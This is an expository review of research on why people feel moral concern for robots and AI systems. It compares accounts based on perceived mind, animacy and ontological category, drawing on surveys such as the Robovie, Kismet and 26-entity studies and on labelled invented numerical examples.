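# Moral concern for robots: perceived mind or ontological category?

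## The competing accounts and what each predicts

People often judge that it is wrong to hurt a robot, and many of them also judge that its owner may sell it or give it away.

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports both judgments in one group of 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. After the children had met the humanoid robot Robovie, 54% said it was not all right to shut it in a closet against its spoken objections, but only 14% denied that a person can own Robovie and 11% that a person can sell it. At least 43% of the children therefore objected to the closet without ruling out a sale.

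Robovie is what researchers call a social or personified robot. Designers give such robots a human or animal persona and make them respond to people through speech, gesture or movement. Researchers in moral psychology and human–robot interaction study how people judge the treatment of these machines, but the psychological literature is small compared with the philosophical literature. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed 294 academic items on the wider subject and found that philosophers or ethicists were lead authors on 28% of them, lawyers on 17% and psychologists on 7%. Much of the philosophical work concerns whether robots deserve moral consideration. The psychological question is descriptive and concerns what people judge and why. Answering it would not settle the philosophical question, since people can be mistaken about which beings matter.

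People who feel moral concern for a robot may be responding to the mind they see in it, to its lifelike behaviour, or to the kind of thing they take it to be. Telling these possibilities apart requires more precise terms, because everyday words such as "alive", "aware" and "autonomous" blur the differences between them.

### Concern, mind and kind

Moral concern means treating what happens to a being as mattering morally, whether in judgment or in behaviour. Someone who ticks "wrong" on a questionnaire about a man kicking a robot dog shows moral concern, and so does someone who steps in to stop the kick. Moral standing is a narrower idea. A being has it if others owe it moral concern for its own sake, and not only for the sake of its owner or anyone else. A bystander who objects to the kick because the robot was expensive is concerned for the owner, and need not think the robot has any standing.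 Harris and Anthis make a similar distinction in the scholarly debate, where moral consideration does not necessarily imply intrinsic moral value.

The distinction makes moral standing hard to measure. Kahn and colleagues point out that earlier researchers concluded that children granted moral standing to the robot dog AIBO if the children said it was not OK to throw AIBO in the garbage. A child might say the same about an expensive computer, only because throwing it away is wasteful. Judging the act wrong therefore shows some kind of concern, but to show that the person grants moral standing, a researcher also needs the person's reason or a comparison with an equally valuable object.

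Mind perception is a person's attribution of mental capacities to another being, whether or not the being has them. An owner who sincerely says that her robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to get back to its charging dock is perceiving a mind. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that all knowledge of other minds is mind perception, because neither self-reports nor measures of brain activity give direct access to them. They also distinguish mind perception from working out what a particular mind contains. A person has to see a robot as the sort of thing that thinks before she can wonder what it is thinking.

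People perceive minds along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example pain or fear. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, remember, communicate and control oneself. A hospital robot that remembers each patient's pills and plans its own round displays agency, and a nurse who thinks it is also afraid of the stairs credits it with experience. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom measured both with questions simple enough for a four-year-old. For experience, they asked whether a character could feel angry, afraid, hungry or happy, and for agency, they asked about the same four abilities listed above.

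Autonomy is the perceived capacity to decide for oneself what to do, and it is narrower than agency. A museum robot with a large memory and fluent speech has plenty of agency, but visitors who know it goes only where an operator sends it will see little autonomy in it.

Animacy is the appearance or judgment that something is alive or that it moves and acts by itself. A four-legged robot that regains its balance after a shove looks animate, even to an engineer who knows exactly which motors moved it. With robots, more than with almost anything else, people can see that something acts by itself and remain quite sure that it is not alive.

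An ontological category is a basic kind of thing in how people see the world, such as human, animal or artifact. *Behaving as or behaving as if* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) describes these categories as fundamental distinctions between the broadest classes of entities, abstract enough to avoid being piecemeal but narrow enough to keep what is essential to each class. "Kitchen appliance," for example, is too narrow. Most people would presumably classify a robot vacuum cleaner as an artifact, but it is less clear whether they would classify a talking humanoid robot as one.

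### The account from perceived mind

Gray and colleagues treat concern for robots as a special case of how people moralize about anything. They start from the idea of a cognitive template, a working model that the mind builds from examples. No strict definition covers all dogs, since some pugs have no tail and basenjis do not bark, yet the word still calls up a furry, barking, four-legged animal. In the same way, they argue, the many acts that people call immoral share a template with two parts, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. ("Patient" is the philosophers' word for a being that can benefit from good or suffer from evil.)

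The template's two roles match the two dimensions of perceived mind, since a being needs agency to be an agent and experience to be a patient. Gray and colleagues cite a large survey in which respondents rated beings as different as babies, animals and God. Ascriptions of moral rights correlated with perceived experience, and ascriptions of responsibility correlated with perceived agency. People protect a puppy, which seems to feel a lot and plan very little, and don't blame it, whereas they blame a corporation and grant it few rights. Gray and Schein (2012), in *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies*, generalize from the correlation and claim that moral rights depend on perceived experience.

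On this account, intelligence alone should not earn a robot protection. Suppose a machine plans, remembers and converses brilliantly, but nobody believes it can feel. People might well blame it for damage it causes, yet hitting it should seem no worse to them than hitting a vending machine. Hitting a clumsy toy that appears to feel pain should seem worse, even if the pain is not real, because Gray and colleagues require only that somebody perceives a suffering patient.

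The account's implications for selling robots are less clear. UNC Psychology's *Dr. Kurt Gray The Mind Club* (2015), a university page about Gray's research, describes entities with minds as having moral status and entities without minds as merely "things" to be bought and sold. If that is right, people who perceive a mind in a robot should object to selling it much as they object to hitting it, and anyone who attributes feelings to a robot but still lets its owner sell it is a counterexample. But the template of agent and suffering patient supports a milder reading, in which a sale wrongs the robot only if people think the robot suffers from it. A change of owner need not cause suffering, and people who would be appalled to see a puppy kicked still buy puppies from breeders. This reading considerably reduces the puzzle about robots, but it still implies that someone who believes a robot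 dreads leaving its family should object to the sale.

The direction of cause is also unclear, and some of the evidence that Gray and colleagues cite shows why. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian found that people they had told to eat beef jerky later ascribed less mind to cows than people who ate cashews. Gray and colleagues count this as further proof that mind and morality go together, and it may be. But it also suggests that what people do to a being, or want to be free to do to it, can change how much mind they see in it. With robots, the change can be an increase. People ascribe more mind to some beings after seeing or reading that they were harmed, a finding known as harm-made mind. A correlation between perceived experience and moral concern is therefore compatible with concern coming first.

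Capacities other than experience might also matter. The scholars Harris and Anthis reviewed most often based moral consideration on sentience or consciousness, but some proposed autonomy, self-control, rationality, dignity or moral reasoning. These proposals concern what ought to count, and ordinary people may not share the most popular view. Perceived autonomy is a plausible alternative to experience as the basis for their judgments about whether someone may own a robot.

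### The account from lifelike behaviour

According to the animacy account, lifelike motion and self-initiated action are enough to arouse concern. A person who sees a robot scramble back to its feet after a shove would wince whether or not she believed, on reflection, that the robot felt anything. This account is more a recurring alternative explanation than the doctrine of a particular school. It comes up whenever a study shows people a robot that moves and reacts, because the movement may have caused the concern that researchers attribute to perceived feelings.

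This account is plausible because people use movement to sort the world from an early age. In the research that Severson and Carlson summarize, children of 24 months already show surprise when artifacts move on their own. Three- and four-year-olds think an animal moves because of something inherent in it, and an artifact because of a mechanism such as batteries. At three, children also attribute growth, breathing, internal organs and the capacity for feelings only to animate things. Self-generated motion is thus a cue to a set of properties that includes feeling. A robot that moves on its own may trigger responses that normally go with the whole set, even in an observer who would say, if asked, that the robot lacks most of those properties.

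Severson and Carlson describe experiments by Nass and colleagues in which adults gave politer feedback about a computer tutor when the computer itself prompted them for it than when they filled in a paper form. The same adults said it is inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Nass and colleagues called this mismatch between behaviour and judgment ethopoeia. It shows that people can respond socially to a computer without saying it has a mind. It is weaker evidence about moral concern, since politeness takes little effort and a desktop computer doesn't move.

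The animacy account and the mind-based account make different predictions about two imaginary robots. The first is a faceless machine that struggles when someone holds it down, but observers are convinced that it feels nothing. The second never moves, but it persuades listeners in a level voice that it is in pain. If animacy drives concern, people should object more to rough handling of the first robot, whereas if perceived experience does, they should object more to rough handling of the second. Real robots rarely separate animacy from perceived experience this cleanly, since the same struggle that makes a robot look animate will make many observers think that it is frightened.

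*Extraordinary entities* (Weisman, 2022), a theoretical paper that draws on some two decades of studies of what lay people believe about robots, distinguishes three senses of "animacy": being a living organism, being a goal-directed agent and being a social partner. Older children and adults agree firmly that robots are not living organisms, and only very young children seem confused. People of all ages are comfortable treating robots as agents that plan, remember and reason. Findings on robots as social and emotional partners are mixed, and they vary with age, culture and period. So if lifelikeness matters to moral concern, it must be because of robots' self-directed action or social responsiveness, since adults do not mistake robots for living things. The account then begins to overlap with mind perception, because an observer who sees a robot as pursuing goals already attributes some agency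 to it.

### The accounts from kind

A person might also decide how to treat a robot based on what it is. In the simplest version of this account, people distinguish only between humans and everything else. Reinecke and colleagues describe the idea that humanoid robots may fail to qualify for the moral status of humans merely because they are not human, however sophisticated they become. The idea is modeled on speciesism, the practice of giving animals less moral weight because of their species. They cite work by Caviola and others in which adults tended to put humans before animals such as chimpanzees, even when the researchers held intelligence and similar factors constant. If people treat machines the same way, they should show more concern for a human than for a robot even when the two are matched for perceived mind.

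A related idea, substratism, is giving a being less moral weight because of the material it is made of. A substratist has a reason to rank a dog above a robot dog, because one is flesh and the other is metal and plastic, while a person who cares only about membership of the human species has no such reason, since neither is human. Studies that compare robots only with humans cannot separate the two attitudes.

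The distinction between human and non-human explains well why selling a robot is acceptable, since people buy and sell all sorts of non-human things, including animals they love. It does not explain why hurting the robot should be wrong. For that, the account needs another factor, most obviously perceived feeling or lifelike behaviour.

A bolder version, the new ontological category hypothesis, is that people come to treat social robots as a basic kind of their own, neither living being nor ordinary artifact. Severson and Carlson report that Kahn, Freier and others raised the possibility in 2004. Its present name comes from a 2011 paper by Kahn, Reichert and colleagues, *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction*, which proposed that personified robots "may represent a new ontological category". In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott takes a similar view and suggests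 describing robots as "liminal", though he is writing about what robots are becoming as well as how people see them.

Kahn and colleagues explain the idea with the colour orange. Someone asked whether an orange object is red or yellow may answer that it is neither and both. The question partly makes sense to her, but red and yellow have combined into a distinct colour. When the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% of the children said that it was "in between" living and not living or that it fitted neither category. The researchers suggest the phrase "technologically alive" for robots that organize themselves, adjust to events, learn and communicate, all without biology. The suggestion is highly speculative, as they acknowledge. A child who says "half living, half not" may have a third category in mind, but she may just as well be using the two old ones and finding that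 neither quite applies.

Severson and Carlson saw that hesitant answers would not be enough and listed five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis needs. People's attributions must cut across the old categories, for example by granting a robot intelligence and feelings while denying it biology. The attributions must be sincere, because a child who is only pretending that a robot has feelings has not reclassified it. People should see robots as similar to living things in function, not structure, so that a robot counts as intelligent in its own way. The attributions must not disappear as children grow up. Finally, there should be a cohort effect, in which children who grow up among sophisticated robots think of them differently than earlier generations did.

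The last requirement is central to the later version by Kahn and Shen (2017), in *NOC NOC, Who's There*. As Weisman summarizes the argument, today's adults may go on treating robots as exceptions to a two-way division between animate and inanimate, while children who grow up with social robots build a system with a third category, perhaps "social technology", equal in rank to animals and artifacts. Interviews conducted in a single year can't test that, and one early result points the other way. In *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things*, Saylor, Somanader and colleagues (2011) asked three- and four-year-olds which properties of living things and of machines belonged to humanoid robots, a girl and a camera. The four-year-olds tended to treat the robots like inanimate things, and the three-year-olds were less consistent. At least for these children, the ordinary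 category seems to have become firmer with age.

Even if people do have a distinct category for robots, it doesn't follow that the category explains their moral concern. It could come with its own rules, such as that a robot may be sold but not hurt, in which case the two judgments would not conflict and there would be no puzzle. But almost any mixture of judgments can be described afterwards as the rule for a new category. To be testable, the hypothesis has to predict that the mixture is stable across different robots and differs from the mixtures people apply to familiar kinds. The belief that robots may be sold but not hurt fails the second condition on its own, because people treat puppies the same way.

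### Weisman's reply, and the question of causal forces

Weisman finds the hypothesis thought-provoking but doubts its premise that robots are exceptional. Plants, germs and spirits also straddle the line between animate beings and inanimate objects, and all of them were part of human life long before robots were. Plants have always been essential to survival, yet young children find them notoriously hard to classify, and cultures construe them differently. Gods and ghosts are no easier to classify. The distinction between animate and inanimate is therefore meaningful but has never been all-or-nothing, and people have managed without inventing a new basic category for each awkward case.

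She concedes that robots may be awkward to classify in a new way. They seem to count as animate in some senses and inanimate in others, while the older cases may count as neither. A virus reproduces and evolves but is biochemically inert on its own, and a ghost is an agent that is by definition no longer alive. Her claim is weaker than Kahn and Shen's, and the evidence on children's hesitant answers supports it at least as well as theirs.

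Weisman's more useful contribution is to separate two questions that the debate had merged, namely what kind of thing a robot is and which causal forces act on it. These forces can be physical (gravity, friction), biological (illness, growth), psychological (goals, memories) or social (relationships). People have a different everyday theory for each set. Folk biology, for example, helps them predict what will happen to a sick cat but is useless for billiard balls. Humans are subject to all four sets. Lay people see robots as subject to physical and psychological forces but not biological ones, and children see them as subject to social forces too. A person can hold this view without having decided whether a robot is animate. When she encounters a robot, the question of which forces act on it is probably more urgent, because she needs to know what the robot will do next.

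Weisman's distinction also applies to moral concern, though she is not writing about it. Seeing psychological forces at work in a robot is very nearly the same as perceiving a mind in it, so her second question belongs with the account of Gray and colleagues, and her first with the accounts based on kind. She argues that the answers to the two questions shape each other in a continuing cycle. A child who learns that food fuels processes in cells may notice what plants and animals have in common and form the category of living thing, which then leads her to look for other shared processes, such as reproduction. With robots, the cycle could go either way. A society that classes robots as inanimate objects may conclude that nobody should treat them as social partners, but repeated encounters with robots that have convincing goals and relationships and no biology may eventually lead it to form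 the new category.

She also leaves open whether folk psychology can operate without folk biology. If the two are independent, people could deny that a robot has a body like theirs and still credit it with a full set of feelings. If they are entangled, people who judge that a robot is not biological will be less likely to judge that it can feel, and what looks like a response to the robot's mind will partly be a response to the kind of thing it is.

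### Predictions for five ways of treating a robot

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to particular acts. The entries below are inferences from each account's premises, and a proponent might dispute some of them. "Sacrificing" means destroying a robot, or letting it be destroyed, to save someone else.

| Act | Perceived mind | Animacy | Human against non-human | New ontological category |
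|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting | Worse the more pain people think the robot can feel | Worse if the robot moves and acts by itself; a still robot gets little concern | Less bad than hitting a human, even at equal perceived mind | Worse than hitting a tool, by a rule that holds for social robots in general |
| Insulting | Wrong if people think the robot can feel hurt; understanding the words is not enough | Little concern, unless the robot visibly recoils | Less bad than insulting a human, even at equal perceived mind | Possibly wrong, if the kind includes being a social partner |
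| Selling or giving away | Harder to accept the more people think the robot would suffer from it | No clear objection, since a sale leaves the robot as lively as before | Acceptable, whatever mind people see | May be acceptable even though hurting is not |
| Sharing with | More sharing with a robot that seems able to enjoy what it gets | More sharing with a robot that acts by itself | Less sharing than with a human, even at equal perceived mind | A pattern of its own, perhaps with some goods and not others |
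| Sacrificing | More reluctance the more the robot seems to feel | More reluctance if the robot acts in a lifelike way | The robot goes before the human, even at equal perceived mind | Reluctance depends on the kind and varies little from one social robot to another |

Hitting a robot is the act researchers can stage most vividly, but it is a poor way to distinguish the accounts. If a robot cries out and pulls away after a blow, the perceived-mind and animacy accounts both predict concern, and the accounts based on kind do not rule it out. Selling a robot is a better test because the predictions differ. A strict human/non-human account predicts no objection to the sale, however much mind people perceive in the robot, while Gray and colleagues' account should predict more objection the more the robot seems to suffer from the change. Perceived autonomy might also lead people to object, because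 the robot seems able to decide where to live, whatever it feels.

Most of the table's predictions are comparative, so a study that includes only one robot cannot test them. If half of a sample thinks it wrong to hit a particular robot, that result is consistent with every account. The accounts differ on whether the proportion would rise if the robot seemed to feel more, if it moved more, or if participants learned that what they took for a robot was a person.

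### How kind and perceived mind can combine

The accounts are compatible. Ontological category may affect moral concern directly, as when someone gives a robot less moral weight simply because it is a robot. It may also affect concern indirectly, through perceived mind, as when someone doubts that a robot can feel because it is a machine, and therefore cares less about it. Psychologists call this indirect effect mediation. Much of the dispute about robots is over how large each effect is.

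In an invented example of how researchers estimate the effects of perceived mind and category, participants rate humans and robots from 0 to 10 on how much mind they have and how much moral concern they deserve. Humans average 9 on both ratings, while robots average 3 for mind and 4 for concern. Within each group, each additional point of mind goes with half a point more concern, a slope of 0.5.

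The difference in concern between the kinds is 9 − 4 = 5 points, and the difference in mind is 9 − 3 = 6 points. If half a point of concern goes with each point of mind, the difference in mind accounts for 6 × 0.5 = 3 of the 5 points. The remaining 2 points go to category. As an equation,

concern = 2.5 + 0.5 × mind + 2 × human,

where "human" is 1 for a human and 0 for a robot. A robot and a human with identical mind scores would still differ by 2 points of concern, which looks like plain favouritism towards humans.

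The category effect may be an artefact of poor measurement. Suppose the mind scale has a within-kind reliability of 0.6, which means that only 60% of the variation in mind scores among humans, or among robots, reflects real differences in how much mind people see. The rest is random noise from sources such as careless answers and ambiguous questions. This noise spreads out the mind scores without changing concern, so it flattens the slope relating concern to perceived mind. The observed slope equals the true slope times the reliability, so an observed slope of 0.5 implies a true slope of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Multiplying 0.83 by the 6-point difference in average mind gives 5 points of concern, which is the whole difference between humans and robots and leaves no category effect. The 6-point difference needs no correction because random errors largely cancel in an average of many ratings.

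The result is sensitive to the exact figure, as the same invented data show at other reliabilities:

| Within-kind reliability of the mind scale | Corrected slope | Points due to mind | Points left for category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |

In the bottom row the sign is reversed, so robots receive more concern than we would expect from their perceived minds. The participants are the same in every row, and only the assumed quality of the scale changes.

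Reliability has to be calculated within each kind, because a figure for the whole sample can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the ratings concern humans and half concern robots, and the mind scores within each kind have a variance of 4. If noise makes up 1.6 of that, the reliability within each kind is 0.60. The difference between the two averages adds 9 to the variance of the whole sample, for a total of 13. Noise is then only 1.6 out of 13, and the reliability is 0.88. The scale separates people from robots very well, but the slope depends on how well it separates one robot from another, which it does rather poorly.

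Other errors push the estimate in the opposite direction. Some participants rate everything generously, so ratings of mind and concern rise together even if neither affects the other. Concern may also raise perceived mind, as in harm-made mind. If only half of the original slope of 0.5 reflected an effect of mind on concern, mind would account for 1.5 of the 5 points and category for 3.5. Correcting for noise while ignoring these possibilities can make the estimate worse, because dividing the slope by the reliability also enlarges the part that mind did not cause.

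The results also depend on which questions are used to measure experience. Reinecke and colleagues asked about four feelings, including hunger, which is a sensible choice for comparing children with toy bears. But a robot runs on electricity, so people may rate its hunger low only because they know it is a machine. Suppose that the robots' average of 3 in the example came from scores of 4 for anger, fear and happiness and 0 for hunger, while humans scored 9 on all four. Without the hunger question, the robots would average 4, and the difference in mind would fall from 6 points to 5. At the original slope, mind would then explain 2.5 points instead of 3.

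The split into 3 points for mind and 2 for category also doesn't show why participants rated the robots' minds low. If they did so because they had read the word "robot", then all 5 points are due to category, 3 of them through perceived mind. If they did so because the robots moved stiffly and spoke in a monotone, then the 3 points are due to behaviour, and a more expressive robot would recover some of them. Both cases produce the same averages and the same slope, so to tell them apart a researcher has to vary either the robot's behaviour or what people believe it is, while keeping the other constant.

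## Surveys that rate many kinds of beings for mind and moral worth

In surveys of many kinds of beings, respondents read a line or two about each being, usually with a picture, and rate how much mind it has and how people should treat it. Researchers then look for patterns in the answers. This method shows how robots' ratings compare with those of frogs, babies and corporations, but it is much worse at explaining the differences, because it doesn't vary a robot's behaviour or what people believe it is.

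### Thirteen characters and two dimensions

The perceived-mind account takes its correlations from a survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Some 2,040 people completed 2,399 online questionnaires about 13 characters: seven living humans (ranging from a seven-week-old fetus to the respondent), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet. Respondents read a description of Kismet as a "sociable" robot that perceives social signals and responds with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

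Each questionnaire covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or one personal judgment. Respondents compared the characters in all 78 possible pairs and marked which had more of the capacity. The researchers averaged the answers to score each character on 18 capacities. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, and found two, experience and agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency included self-control, morality, memory and planning. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for another 8%.

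Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that Kismet's agency rating was moderate, between those of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, but its experience rating was about as low as the dead woman's.

Two of the moral questions clearly separated agency from experience. When respondents chose which character deserved more punishment for causing a person's death, their choices correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they chose which character they would find more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. The questionnaires were mostly answered by different people, so the pattern cannot come from individuals trying to keep their own answers consistent.

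However, the harm question does not measure moral standing directly, because Gray and colleagues asked about the respondent's own pain. They also asked which character respondents would save from being destroyed without a trace, and these choices correlated with both dimensions. If saving a being from destruction is a form of moral concern, then moral concern is related to perceived agency as well as perceived experience.

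Each correlation is also calculated across only 13 beings, however many people answered. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.56 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.85, and about −0.34 to 0.71 for a correlation of 0.26. Even these intervals assume a random sample of beings, and the survey's list is not one. Because the list includes only one robot, the survey also cannot show whether people are more concerned about robots that seem more able to feel.

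### Whether two dimensions are enough

*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) argues that the two dimensions may describe how people think beings differ, rather than how they divide up mental life itself. The 2007 analysis grouped capacities together if the same characters were rated as having them. Weisman and colleagues instead looked at which capacities people attribute together to a particular being. In the first of their four studies, half of the participants saw a picture of a robot and half saw a picture of a beetle, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life*.

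They found three groups of capacities, which they called body, heart and mind. The item list in the HRI Scale Database's *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* (2025) puts hunger, pain and fear in the body group; embarrassment, pride, love and guilt in the heart group; and perception, memory and reasoning in the mind group. Pain and pride, which both count as experience in the older scheme, are therefore in different groups. Someone might think a companion robot is capable of affection but be sure that it never gets hungry, and a single experience score would average the two beliefs.

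The body group also includes free will, though one might expect free will to be grouped with reasoning. If people generally tie free will to having a living body, they may see little autonomy in a robot, however independently it behaves. That would matter for judgments about owning robots, but a grouping in survey answers doesn't show that anyone reasons this way.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but he divided them differently. He points out that several capacities in the 2007 analysis loaded almost equally on experience and agency (0.71 and 0.69 for consciousness, for example). When he gave participants longer lists of capacities, agency split into two dimensions. One, moral and mental regulation, covers holding values, deliberating and planning. The other, reality interaction, covers perceiving, remembering and communicating.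 The third dimension, affect, is close to the experience dimension of the 2007 analysis.

A robot could easily score high on one part of agency and low on the other, since people may not think a machine has values just because it can map a room and remember it. Similarly, *Optimus Primed*, a study of how people picture robots, found that people whose idea of a robot included programming credited actual robots with more reality interaction and less affect. A scale that added the two together might have shown no difference.

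The dispute weakens the claim about agency more than the claim about harm. All three schemes group pain and fear together, so a measure based on them probably captures much the same thing whichever scheme is right. But agency no longer looks like a single quantity that robots have in moderate amounts.

### Robots and chatbots among 26 entities

Ladak and colleagues replaced the single robot with 14 AI systems and added 12 other entities for comparison. Their 975 US participants each rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100, based on a picture and a two-sentence description. Agency was the average of the ratings for planning and self-control, and experience was the average of those for pain and pleasure.

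For moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Highest of all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Rock, 4.0 | Adult human, 93.7 |
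| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Plate, 3.6 | Adult human, 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | Plate, 9.3 | Adult human, 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Rock, 11.7 | Adult human, 95.4 |

Jennie is a robotic puppy that responds to touch with realistic movements and sounds, Cicero is a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner. ChatGPT's agency score was around the middle of the AI range, and its experience score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Participants still gave it more moral patiency than a rock, a plate or a hard drive, but they gave every AI less than they gave an ant.

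Jennie fits the perceived-mind account well because participants rated it lowest on agency but highest on experience and moral patiency. Other systems fit less well. Participants rated Cicero highest on agency, but on moral agency they rated it above only Roomba and AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games. They rated the Tesla car about the same as Cicero on experience but considerably higher on moral patiency. The four AIs with the most moral patiency (Jennie, the humanoid Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla) all have physical bodies. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a body may matter apart from any mind.

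The Tesla's score might also reflect the price of a car, because the moral patiency questions do not fully separate concern for the entity from concern for its owner. Based on a supplementary analysis, Ladak and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. The river is a clearer exception, since people saw almost no mind in it but gave it high moral patiency, presumably for reasons unrelated to any feelings it might have.

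Ladak and colleagues consider the AIs' distinct position, with low experience and low to moderate agency, consistent with a new ontological category, but it is only weak evidence for one. As they also note, corporations have the same profile at higher levels. Any group of entities that can plan to some degree but feel little would form such a cluster, even if people rated each entity only on its own capacities.

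### Correlations across kinds and within one kind

A high correlation across many kinds of beings can arise even if perceived mind has no influence within any of them. In an invented example, people rate four humans, four animals and four robots:

| Kind | Perceived experience | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88, 92, 96, 100 | 96, 90, 96, 94 |
| Animals | 64, 68, 72, 76 | 72, 66, 72, 70 |
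| Robots | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 22, 16, 22, 20 |

Across all 12 beings, the correlation between perceived experience and moral concern is 0.99, but within each kind (humans, animals and robots) it is exactly zero. Once we know that something is a robot, knowing how much feeling people see in it doesn't help predict how much concern it will get. The 0.99 arises because perceived experience differs between the three kinds, so a person who cared only about kind could have produced these figures.

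A weak correlation among robots can also be misleading. Suppose that each point of perceived experience adds half a point of concern, and that other influences scatter concern with a standard deviation of 5 points. With the experience scores in the table, the expected correlation is about 0.96 across the 12 beings but only 0.41 among the four robots. Experience affects concern equally in both cases, but the robots' experience scores span just 12 points, so the other influences obscure much of the effect. It is therefore safer to compare slopes, the amount of concern that goes with each extra point of perceived experience.

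The real data show this difference. Among the 14 AIs, agency and experience together explained 18% of the variance in moral patiency ratings. Across all 26 entities, a model that also included whether the entity was an AI explained 48%. But the slope for experience was 0.43 among the AIs alone, compared with 0.43 for non-AIs and 0.52 for AIs in the larger model. Perceived feeling is therefore still linked to moral concern when the comparison is limited to machines. These slopes come from individual ratings, though, so they partly reflect disagreement between people about the same robot.

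The slope also implies that perceived mind explains only part of the gap in moral patiency between Jennie and Roomba. Jennie scored 12.0 points higher on experience, which at 0.43 per point predicts a gap of 5.2 points. The actual gap was 17.5. Agency can't explain the rest, because Jennie had the lowest agency of any AI. That leaves about 12 points for other influences, such as Jennie's lifelike appearance or its role as a companion. Noise in the ratings could have flattened the slope, as in the earlier example of mediation, but the true slope would have to be more than three times as steep to explain the whole gap.

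The apparent penalty for being a machine also depends on how the model treats beings without minds. In the model of all 26 entities, an AI starts 17.7 points below a non-AI when both score zero for mind. This looks like substratism, but the model's straight line fits the humans and animals at the top of the scale and not the objects at the bottom. From a rock's mind ratings and type alone, the model would give it about 35 points of moral patiency, whereas participants gave it 11.7, less than any AI. The penalty therefore comes largely from comparing AIs with hypothetical mindless beings, not with real objects.

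The surveys show that people feel more moral concern for some AIs than for others, which counts against the idea that concern depends only on whether something is a machine. Perceived mind predicts some of these differences, but the surveys cannot show that perceiving a mind causes the concern. Participants in the 2025 study answered the mind and moral questions about each entity on a single page, so someone who had decided that Jennie deserved kindness may have rated it as able to feel a little pleasure to be consistent.

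### Attitudes that go with moral consideration

Researchers can also compare how different people rate the same kind of entity. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) analysed answers from 283 US adults who rated robots and AI as one group. Respondents who saw more mind in current AIs were less inclined to exclude AIs from considerations of fairness (a correlation of −0.41) and more supportive of policies to protect them (0.43). The corresponding correlations for the minds they expected future AIs to have were −0.58 and 0.60. Because everyone rated the same kind, differences between kinds cannot explain these correlations. Some respondents may rate everything generously, and the mind score combines thinking with feeling, but the results suggest that perceived mind matters within a single kind.

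Substratism was the strongest predictor of excluding AIs. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on substratism scored about half a standard deviation higher on exclusion (standardized weight 0.48), after controlling for the other traits in the model. Before substratism was added to the model, a general tendency to anthropomorphize had a weight of −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

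The weights of 0.48 for kind and 0.07 for mind aren't a fair comparison. The anthropomorphism scale measures a broad disposition, with questions about the emotions of cheetahs as well as the consciousness of robots. Perceived mind in AIs was one of the study's outcomes and wasn't tested alongside substratism as a predictor. The correlation of −0.41 can't substitute for a weight because it doesn't control for the other traits.

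One item on the substratism scale is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Agreeing with it is very close to excluding AIs from moral consideration, so part of the 0.48 is probably the same opinion measured twice. The item also mentions humans rather than materials, so it does not separate substratism from favouritism towards humans.

Substratism also predicted seeing less mind in future AIs, with a weight of −0.30. This is consistent with attitudes to the category affecting concern partly through perceived mind, though Pauketat and Anthis did not test mediation. It is also consistent with people adopting substratist views because they doubt that machines will ever feel anything.

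### Beliefs about subjective experience in AI

Ratings from 0 to 100 do not show whether people sincerely believe that any machine feels. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked more directly in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They defined subjective experience as perceiving or feeling things from one's own point of view, which is broader than experience in the sense of pain and fear.

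The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. The means were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority gave much larger figures. For 2034, the medians rose to 30% for the public and 25% for researchers, and for 2100 they rose to 60% and 70%.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median answers were 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. By that standard, most respondents had no reason to extend moral consideration to the AIs of 2024. Yet Ladak and colleagues' participants rated harming AIs as more wrong than harming a rock or a plate. Either people set a stricter standard when asked for one, or some of the concern they report comes from something other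 than belief in subjective experience.

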